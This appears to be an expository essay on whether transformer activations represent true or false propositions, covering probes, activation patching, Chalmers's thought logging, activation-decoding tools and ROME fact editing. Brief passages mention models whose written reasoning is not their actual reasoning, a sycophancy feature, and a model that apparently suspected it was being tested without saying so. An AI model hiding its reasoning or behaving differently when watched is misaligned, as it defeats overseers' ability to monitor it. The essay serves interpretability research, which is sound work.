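# Propositions in the middle layers of transformers, and whether activations can be true or false

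## Transformer layers, propositions and truth-bearers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it produces many vectors, which are lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by working out what these vectors represent. Much of their work is about single concepts, such as Paris or the plural. Researchers are less sure whether any vector represents a complete proposition, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Propositions are true or false, so a vector that represents one might be true or false too, as a belief is. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that nobody can understand an AI system without finding the propositions in it.

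### One sentence in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For simplicity, we can treat each word in the Eiffel Tower sentence as one token, which gives six positions.

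Each token then receives an embedding, a starting vector that depends only on the token. "Paris" starts from the same embedding in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and in one about the Trojan prince. A stack of layers, several dozen in many models, then revises the vector at each position, and each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions: the vector at "Tower" takes in a weighted mixture of information from "The", "Eiffel" and "Tower" itself, with the weights depending on what is relevant in context. A feed-forward network, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. The running sum at a position is the residual stream, and for position $i$ and layer $\ell$ it is

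$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}.$$

This vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries in the four base models examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

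Information in such a model flows only from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, which limits where a proposition could be. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" produce identical vectors at every layer through the word "in". If the vector at "Tower" already contains information about Paris, that information comes from training, because the sentence has not yet mentioned the city. The vectors for the true and false sentences can differ only from the last word onward. In the lowest layers, the vector at "Paris" is little more than the word's embedding, and at the top it feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, which may be just a full stop. The middle layers are therefore the obvious place to look for a proposition, although the architecture does not guarantee that one is there.

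Saying that a model represents something "at layer 15" therefore gives only part of the location, because a location is a layer and a token position together. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one location while processing one input.

A transformer's weights are the numbers inside its attention and feed-forward components. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input, whereas activations last only as long as the computation that needs them. Chalmers connects this difference to an older distinction in the philosophy of mind between dispositional beliefs and active judgments. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and this dispositional belief would correspond to something in a network's weights. A judgment that the person is actively making would correspond to activations. Where a model stores a fact is therefore a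 separate question from where it represents that fact during a given computation.

Training has two phases. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, often using trillions of words of text (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and then train it to favour answers that people or other models rate higher. Both phases change the weights, and the activations for a given sentence change only as a result.

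### Propositions and truth

A proposition is what a declarative sentence says. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "La tour Eiffel est à Paris" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) notes that the term is used for the primary bearers of truth and falsity, the objects of belief, the referents of that-clauses and the meanings of sentences, and questions whether a single kind of thing can fill all these roles. A truth-bearer is anything that is itself true or false, and its truth value is whichever of the two applies. Propositions are the standard example. On the usual view, a sentence or belief is true because the proposition it expresses, or has as its content, is true.

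On one standard view, a proposition has concepts as its parts, here the Eiffel Tower, Paris and the relation of being in. But finding the concepts is not enough to find the proposition. Chalmers imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and the list of active concepts does not settle which. These are commands, which are neither true nor false, but *Eiffel Tower*, *Paris* and *in* likewise fit both "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris". Similarly, "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" share all their concepts, yet one can be true while the other is false. A list of concepts leaves out how they combine, and there is nothing to be true or false until they do.

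The combination need not have the structure of a sentence. Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and on that view it has no grammatical parts. Chalmers also counts map-like representations, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings, among the states whose content can be true or false. So an activation could represent the tower as being in Paris without containing a subject, a verb and a place in any recognisable order.

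A proposition is also distinct from the attitude someone takes toward it. A person can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, suppose it for the sake of argument, or want it to be true. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes, and not all of them can be mistaken. If the tower were in Rome, the belief would be false, but the wish would only be unfulfilled and the supposition would not be an error. So if researchers found a false proposition in a network, they would still not know whether the network was mistaken.

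Research on truth in language models also conflates the claim that an internal state has true or false content with the claim that an internal state marks a sentence as true.

A state can have a truth value without marking anything as true. A thermostat, an example Chalmers uses for a different purpose, illustrates this. If a state of the thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and the room is at 70, the content of that state is false. But the thermostat has no other component that classifies its readings, or anyone's sentences, as true or false.

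Ticks on an exam paper show the reverse. The tick beside "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" looks exactly like the tick beside "Penguins are birds". Each marks its sentence as true but has no content about towers or penguins, so nobody could tell from the ticks alone what they mark as true. A tick does have content of a sort, namely that this answer is correct, and it can be mistaken, but that content is incomplete without the sentence it refers to. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for something much like a tick when they ask whether a language model has an internal tag for true and false sentences that it uses to work out what to output. Finding that tag would not amount to finding the proposition that the tower is in Paris, nor would finding the proposition establish that the tag exists.

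### Information, use and how to test for them

A vector is only a list of numbers, and a theory of what gives it content is called a psychosemantics. Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories have converged on two conditions for representation. Under the information condition, a state represents a feature only if it reliably carries information about that feature, typically because the feature causes the state. The use condition adds that the system's later processing must use this information, so that changing the state would change behaviour in a way that makes sense given the supposed content.

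Neither condition by itself explains how a representation could be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, its content would be "fly or bee", and the frog would never make a mistake. The usual remedy is to appeal to function. The state represents flies because evolution selected it for detecting flies, so it is in error when a bee triggers it. For a language model, training would have to take the place of evolution. An activation can be false only if it can be in error, so anyone who wants to call one false needs an account of this kind.

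Probes test the information condition. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off activations. The researcher collects sentences with known labels, runs each one through the model, records the activation $x$ at a chosen layer and position, and fits a vector of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

$$w \cdot x + b$$

comes out positive for one class and negative for the other. Accuracy on sentences held back from the fitting shows whether the probe has learned something general. If the labels are "true" and "false", $w$ gives a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. A linear probe of this kind registers only the component of $x$ that lies along $w$, and an activation can move any distance at right angles to $w$ without changing the score. The probe never sees the text itself; Herrmann and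 Levinstein compare it to guessing from a brain scan whether someone accepts a claim. They also warn that several properties coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences, among them being true and easy to verify online, so that a very accurate probe may have found one of those. And a probe is a tool from outside the model. As Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, point out, it is not the model's own readout, the later computation that turns what the model represents into an answer.

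Testing whether a model uses the information in an activation requires an intervention, and the most common one in this literature is activation patching. Suppose that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, starts the Colosseum run, and at one layer replaces the activation at "Colosseum" with the stored one from "Tower". The remaining layers then compute as usual. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied vector contained information that later layers use to name the city. Repeating the swap at other layers and positions shows where that information is. The method is imprecise because it copies the whole vector, including whatever else it held about the tower. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swaps activations between versions of a model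 from before and after a stage of training, while both process the same prompt. A change in the answers then shows where in the network the training took effect.

### What further training can change

Further training changes a model's weights and therefore its activations. It can alter at least three relevant things: the content the model represents, how the model encodes that content, and the readout. A frozen probe, which is trained before the change and applied unmodified afterwards, responds differently to each kind of change.

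Content can disappear, or other content can replace it. If it disappears, the frozen probe fails, and so does a fresh probe trained on the new activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) produced this outcome with a training objective that pulled a model's activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves. Fresh probes also lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before. As an example of replacement, suppose someone retrains a model to represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, without changing anything else. A frozen probe for cities would still work and would now return "Rome", and a frozen probe for truth might score "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true. Both probes would seem to have got worse if we judged them by the tower's actual location, but they would be correctly detecting the model's new content.

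In representational drift, the model keeps the content but encodes it along different directions in activation space. A fresh probe still succeeds, but a frozen probe may fail, depending on the new directions. In Dingeto's experiments, frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The information had survived, since an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift), fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the recovery.

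Tsatsos found much less damage. He trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in four base models. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one post-trained by the developer as a chat model and one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction between the two classes had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. The drift mostly preserved the separation between the classes along $w$, the only direction the probe measures. These probes detected harm rather than truth, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that the truth direction is highly similar in base and post-trained models. A measured rotation alone is therefore poor evidence that a probe has stopped working.

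In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether a model has lost content or only changed how it represents it. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained probes to recover which task a prompt had assigned to which name. Over post-training, the accuracy of a frozen probe changed differently from that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint. Refitting can recover accuracy lost to drift in the representation, but any loss that remains does not necessarily mean the content is gone, because a linear probe also fails when content survives in a form that no single direction captures.

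If only the readout changes, the frozen probe keeps its accuracy and a newly trained probe does no better, but the model's answers still change. Laubrock's results for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" come close to this pattern. Probes classified these statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models made little use of this information in their answers, and post-training corrected the answers.

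However, if a probe recovers the correct label but the model answers wrongly, that does not necessarily mean information was lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct a small counterexample. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the model give answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The score for answer 1 is then −2 or −1, both below 0, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z = 1$. A probe on the model's final activation could be right in all those cases. But the score for answer 1 also determines $Z$ exactly, so the information reached the output scores intact. The error occurs only in the last step, when the model picks the answer with the higher score.

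## Chalmers's proposal to log an AI system's propositional attitudes

Chalmers circulated his paper in January 2025 as a rough draft. Its conclusion is an empty heading, and in his notes he lists sections he still planned to write, so the paper sets out a research programme more than a theory. It distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which aims to identify the concepts a system is using, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositional interpretability, which aims to identify the system's propositional attitudes. Propositional interpretability therefore also has to work out how the concepts combine and what attitude the system takes to the result.

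A system's attitude toward a proposition matters in practice. A system that believes an earthquake has happened may be useful, but one that has an earthquake as its goal is dangerous. An AI system might also believe that banks often refuse loans to members of some group, or it might aim for that outcome.

Chalmers introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, because it has a goal temperature as well as a reading. A language model could therefore have a generalized attitude without believing anything in the way a person does. The content of that attitude could still be false, so the concept is useful for asking whether an activation can be false. Chalmers expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more exact categories as they learn more.

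### Radical interpretation

The programme has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. In 1973, Donald Davidson described radical interpretation, in which an interpreter who initially knows nothing about a person's beliefs, desires or language has to work them out from behaviour. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version that gives the interpreter far more evidence. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his brain, and have to work out what he believes, desires and means.

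Chalmers sides with Lewis and replaces the physical facts with computational ones: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. A chess program that makes a losing move might want to win and have misjudged the position, or it might want to lose and have judged the position correctly. The move fits both interpretations, but the internal facts might show which is correct. Lewis's task was hypothetical because nobody has a complete record of Karl's brain, whereas researchers can have a nearly complete record of a neural network and can rerun it under different conditions.

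Even with a complete record, the interpreter would need a psychosemantics, and no complete one exists. Chalmers thinks information-based theories work well for perception but poorly for concepts such as addition or democracy. Use-based theories handle abstract concepts better, but often leave it indeterminate what a state represents. That would be a serious problem for an interpreter who wants a single list of beliefs, because if two lists fit all the facts equally well, the choice between them depends on the interpreter, not the network.

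### The thought log

Chalmers's concrete goal is what he calls thought logging, which means listing a system's propositional attitudes over time, or as many of the important ones as possible. In his example, a chess program's log starts with the goal of winning the game. Next comes a judgment, with credence (degree of belief) 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. The log then records the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. Only the judgment could be mistaken.

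Lewis had already suggested a format for such entries: Karl believes or desires, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses in a given context. Chalmers would add other attitudes, such as supposing and intending. He also allows for propositions that no human sentence expresses, which might need a new notation.

A complete log could be infinitely long, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, at least dispositionally. One of Chalmers's solutions is to log only occurrent attitudes, the ones active at the time. These correspond to a network's activations and not its weights, so such a log would be a running interpretation of activations. He also describes extending the log with reason logging, which would record which attitudes led to which others, and mechanism logging, which would record the internal processes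 responsible for each attitude.

### What Chalmers says about middle layers

Chalmers's evidence about where a network represents a proposition comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues applied to GPT models in 2022. They corrupted a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece. As expected, the last token in the last layer mattered most for recovering the answer, followed by certain activations in a middle layer. Chalmers writes that this "tends to suggest that this middle layer is crucial to representing" the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

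Chalmers makes a hedged claim that the middle layers are crucial to representing one fact. They could be crucial to a representation without containing it, just as a fuse is crucial to a lamp's light without containing the light. The philosopher Jakub Mácha (2026) reads Chalmers as making the stronger claim that propositions are located in the middle layers. Chalmers's draft does not generalise that far, and it lists several reasons for caution about causal tracing.

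The most important limitation of causal tracing is that the representation it finds seems fragile. Researchers can edit the relevant middle layer so that the model's answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the answers may even include advice to fly there to see it. Yet the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also reports that models handle "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately. A state that represented the proposition should work in both directions and not depend on wording. Causal tracing also examines only one fact at a time, and so far it has covered only facts that a model might believe, not its goals or probabilities.

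### How far existing methods get

Probing has similar limits. Researchers have used probes to recover the contents of squares on an Othello board and facts from short stories, and interventions on the activations strengthen the case that the model uses this information. But a researcher has to choose the proposition beforehand and know when it is true, which is easy for a board game but hard for most of the world. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probes from belief-like states to goals. Causal tracing and probing therefore only test for propositions that researchers have already thought of, but a log must also include unexpected ones.

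Sparse autoencoders come closer to doing this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping nearly all the $f_i(x)$ at zero. Nobody specifies in advance what the directions, or features, should stand for. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on an intermediate layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with only around 100 features active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

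Recording the active features for every token would give something like a concept log. Chalmers finds this promising but notes that just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. The Golden Gate feature could also respond to other bridges. A feature labelled "sycophancy" was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a model can flatter someone without having a concept of flattery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more general worry that a label tested by how well it predicts a feature's activity may score well because it describes something that merely correlates with what the feature does, and then fail on different data.

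Even perfect labels for a model's features would mostly name concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers allows that some features may stand for propositions, such as one that seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe, but he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. This is plausible because 1,000 people and 200 countries are only 1,200 concepts but yield 200,000 propositions about who lives where. A network therefore needs some way to combine concepts, and an interpreter has to detect the combinations. Chalmers suggests that researchers might pair sparse autoencoders with the probes of Jiahai Feng and colleagues, which detect when a model has bound a name to a country.

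Chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, already consists of sentences, some of which state goals or probabilities. But Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's written reasons are often not its actual ones. Chains of thought probably also omit much of what happens internally, and we can learn little from them about systems that do not reason this way.

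### Mistakes, surroundings and quasi-beliefs

Some critics argue that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers replies that people also give many wrong answers. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, that suggests it has a false belief. If its answer changes with the prompt, it probably makes different judgments at different times and has no stable, dispositional belief. Each of those judgments might still be true or false, and a log of activations would record them.

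Externalism, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on the environment, raises another difficulty. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid that looks and behaves like water is a different substance, XYZ. People there use the word "water" for XYZ, even if they are internally identical to us. If the same holds for AI systems, two networks with identical activations could represent different propositions. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or logging only narrow content, which depends on internal states alone. A log of narrow content could use "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". But the entry "the clear liquid around here is H₂O" would be true on Earth and false on Twin Earth, so even a reader who knew all of chemistry would need to know where the system was to tell which entries are true.

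In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers later described the language models we interact with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes *p* if we can suitably interpret it as believing *p* on the basis of its behaviour, whether or not it has genuine beliefs. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. He thinks philosophers eventually have to decide whether a language model's belief is genuine.

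Quasi-belief is behavioural, which makes it closer to Davidson's approach than to Lewis's. It belongs to the quasi-agent, which Chalmers identifies with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the model or the hardware. A quasi-agent could therefore quasi-believe something false even if no single activation had false content.

### Reading words from activations

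Several groups have since built tools that produce something closer to a log. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ alters the final-layer vector at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts. With $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at position $i$ and $L$ for the last layer, this gives the matrix

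$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad j \geq i.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation, on average, makes the model more likely to output now or later.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resulting lists were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and predictions of the next token in the last few. In between, they contained words for what the model was working on. When the researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and finally "seven" in successively later layers, although none of these words appeared in the copied text. The representations also affected what the model said. After the model had silently chosen soccer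 as a sport, replacing the soccer component with the one for rugby made it answer "Rugby".

This supports a special role for the middle layers in representing concepts, but not yet propositions. Suppose the lens had shown "eight" where the model needed "seven". The proposition that 3² − 2 is 8 would be false, but the word "eight" would not be, and we supply most of that proposition ourselves because we know the task. In safety tests, the lens likewise showed "fake" but not what was fake. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends readouts from single tokens to longer expressions, but it still scores individual concepts.

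A log made with the lens would also have gaps. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage that called for a past-tense verb, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model had used the information without representing it in the form that the lens detects.

### Decoding activations into sentences

Other methods train a language model to describe activations in full sentences. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a decoder to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and researchers insert that model's activations into the oracle's prompt as though they were words. They train the oracle on question-and-answer data, classification tasks,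 and predicting the text before or after the activations. In some tests, the oracle had to report information that the text never stated, using activations from fine-tuned models that were not included in its training.

However, an oracle's correct answer can be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activation and then answer from that text. If it reconstructs "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and answers that the tower is in Paris, we learn only that the activation preserved the words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to report something is equally hard to interpret.

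The method closest to open-ended thought logging does without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation into a text description. The other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average error

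$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(V(x)) \rVert^2.$$

Before this joint training, the researchers train both copies on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. After this first stage, the pair explains about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in activations, and joint training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent. The researchers evaluated three autoencoders, each of which described activations two-thirds of the way through a Claude model.

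The descriptions contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers gave Qwen3-8B English essays and asked for the writer's native language. They then asked it to judge from descriptions of a few of its own activations at layer 24 of 36 instead. The model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for nearly all of 32 ways of asking about such attributes. The autoencoders can also still work after small changes to a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in explained variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original.

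But the descriptions are often wrong. According to one description, a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the text never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as reconstruction improved. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true.

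### Why a false description does not make an activation false

When a description is false, the verbalizer may have introduced the error. It produces sentences for any vector it receives. Suppose an activation contains the concepts *Eiffel Tower* and *Paris* but nothing about how they are related. A verbalizer that has already learned where the tower is could still output "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", adding a proposition that was not in the activation.

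Even when a sentence accurately reports information in an activation, the activation need not be something that can be true or false. A scientist can conclude from a narrow tree ring that the summer of 1816 was cold. Her conclusion can be true or false, but the ring only carries information about the weather, and misreading it would not make the ring false. A true report can also describe false content. If a model represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, the sentence "The model represents the tower as being in Rome" would be true, although the tower is not in Rome.

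Interventions provide better evidence than descriptions alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions of one activation so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the original activation. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did, so the model used something that the description had captured. But the edit replaced the concept of *reward* with *penalty*. A stronger test for a proposition would keep the concepts and change only how they combine, for example by changing "even numbers earn a reward and odd ones a penalty" to the reverse.

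The attitude would remain uncertain even then. Some descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even though its written answer gave no sign of this. The researchers could not check this against the model's actual belief, which they call unobservable. They could only show that such descriptions became more or less frequent under conditions that should affect the belief.

### Whether propositions are the right unit

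A deeper objection is that networks may not compute with propositions at all. The tools that come closest to a network's own components find features, words and directions. Sentences appear only once a language model has been trained to write them. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that a network which stores many facts across the same weights has no separate state for each one. A log can also omit important differences between networks. Two networks might both judge that 47 × 86 is 4,042, but one memorised the answer and the other calculated it. Their log entries would be identical, though we could rely only on the second network for a new multiplication.

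Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict a system's behaviour better than propositional attitudes do. He defends propositional attitudes as one useful kind of explanation among several, because they give reasons people can understand and capture patterns that the algorithmic details obscure. For example, many networks with different weights might recommend a flight to Rome because they represent the Eiffel Tower as being there. Mechanism logging could distinguish a network that memorised the product of two numbers from one that calculated it. He also doesn't think a system needs sentence-like internal symbols to have propositional attitudes, since humans may not have such symbols either and we still explain each other's behaviour by what we believe and want.

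This is a good defence of attributing propositional attitudes to a whole system, but it gives much less support to the idea that a single activation can be true or false. If a belief about the Eiffel Tower is a pattern spread over many layers, positions and possible answers, the system can be wrong about the tower without any one vector being false.

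## Locating and editing one fact in the middle layers of GPT models

Chalmers's evidence about middle layers comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). To find where a language model stores facts, they traced how activations carry a fact to the output, then tested their conclusions by rewriting weights. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and repeated the tracing on GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers). All three models had only been pretrained, so we cannot infer from these results whether a fact would be in the same place after post-training.

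In these experiments, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model has to predict the object.

### Causal tracing in three runs

In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. This removes much of the information about which building the prompt describes but leaves "is in downtown" intact, so "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run, an activation patch, starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers restore the clean run's activation at one layer and one position and check whether "Seattle" becomes more likely again.

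Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,x}(o)$ for its probability after restoring activation $x$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the activation are

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,x}(o) - P_*(o).$$

Meng and colleagues found that, over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct object from 27 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. This effect at the subject was a new discovery, while the large effects in the top layers at the last token of the prompt were expected. "Middle" is a loose description of layer 15, which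 is only a third of the way up the model, as the researchers count layers from 0.

A restored activation might produce this result just by identifying the Space Needle, which the noise hides, without containing anything about Seattle. To test this, the researchers restored an activation at the subject but froze the later MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, whereas those from higher layers kept most of it. So in the lowest layers, the activation identifies the subject, but the model still needs the MLPs above it to produce "Seattle". In higher layers, the activation already includes what those MLPs contribute. Freezing the attention outputs instead of the MLP outputs produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

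Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add memorised properties of that subject to the residual stream. Attention in the upper layers then copies this information to the last position. No single MLP seems to supply the whole fact, because restoring one MLP's output had a negligible effect. Restoring MLP outputs across ten consecutive layers recovered 6.6 points, while doing the same with attention outputs recovered only 1.6 points at the subject.

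Some facts did not fit the pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model's answer depended mainly on the word "Madame". This looks more like a guess based on a French title than a recalled fact about her, and causal tracing would locate the source of a good guess as readily as the source of knowledge.

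The token position of the effect matters more than the layer for the question of propositions. An activation in a GPT model depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Needle" is the same in "The Space Needle is in downtown" as in "The Space Needle opened in", where the right answer is a year. It therefore cannot represent which of the building's properties the prompt asks about. It might contain the city, the year and the architect together, with later layers selecting one.

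### ROME and the MLP as a store of keys and values

If the middle MLPs store facts, a researcher should be able to change a stored fact by changing the MLPs' weights. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this. ROME calculates one change and writes it directly into one layer, rather than training the model on documents that state the new fact and letting the training algorithm find the necessary changes.

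An MLP's last step multiplies a vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. ROME treats $k$ as a key, which identifies a subject, and $Wk$ as the value that the layer has stored under that key. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method first computes a key $k_*$ for "Eiffel Tower" by averaging over short texts that end with this name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Rome" when $v_*$ replaces the MLP's output at "Tower". A second term in the objective discourages changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The new weight matrix is

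$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer already uses. The formula ensures that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ and, subject to that constraint, minimizes the layer's total squared error on the old keys. The update has rank one, so it can only add multiples of the vector $\Lambda$ to the layer's output, and the multiple depends on the input key.

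A two-dimensional example shows why $C$ matters. Let the first entry of a value stand for Paris and the second for Rome. The Eiffel Tower has key $(1, 0)$, the Louvre has the overlapping key $(0.5, 1)$, and the original matrix gives both the value $(1, 0)$, which is Paris:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We want the Eiffel Tower to have the value $(0, 1)$. If we ignore the other keys and set $C$ to the identity matrix, then $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$ and

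$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The tower's value is now Rome, but the Louvre's value has become $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the two cities. The Louvre's key overlaps with the tower's, so half of the change also applied to the Louvre.

If we compute $C$ from the two keys instead, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1, -0.5)$, which is at right angles to the Louvre's key. The same $\Lambda$ now gives

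$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

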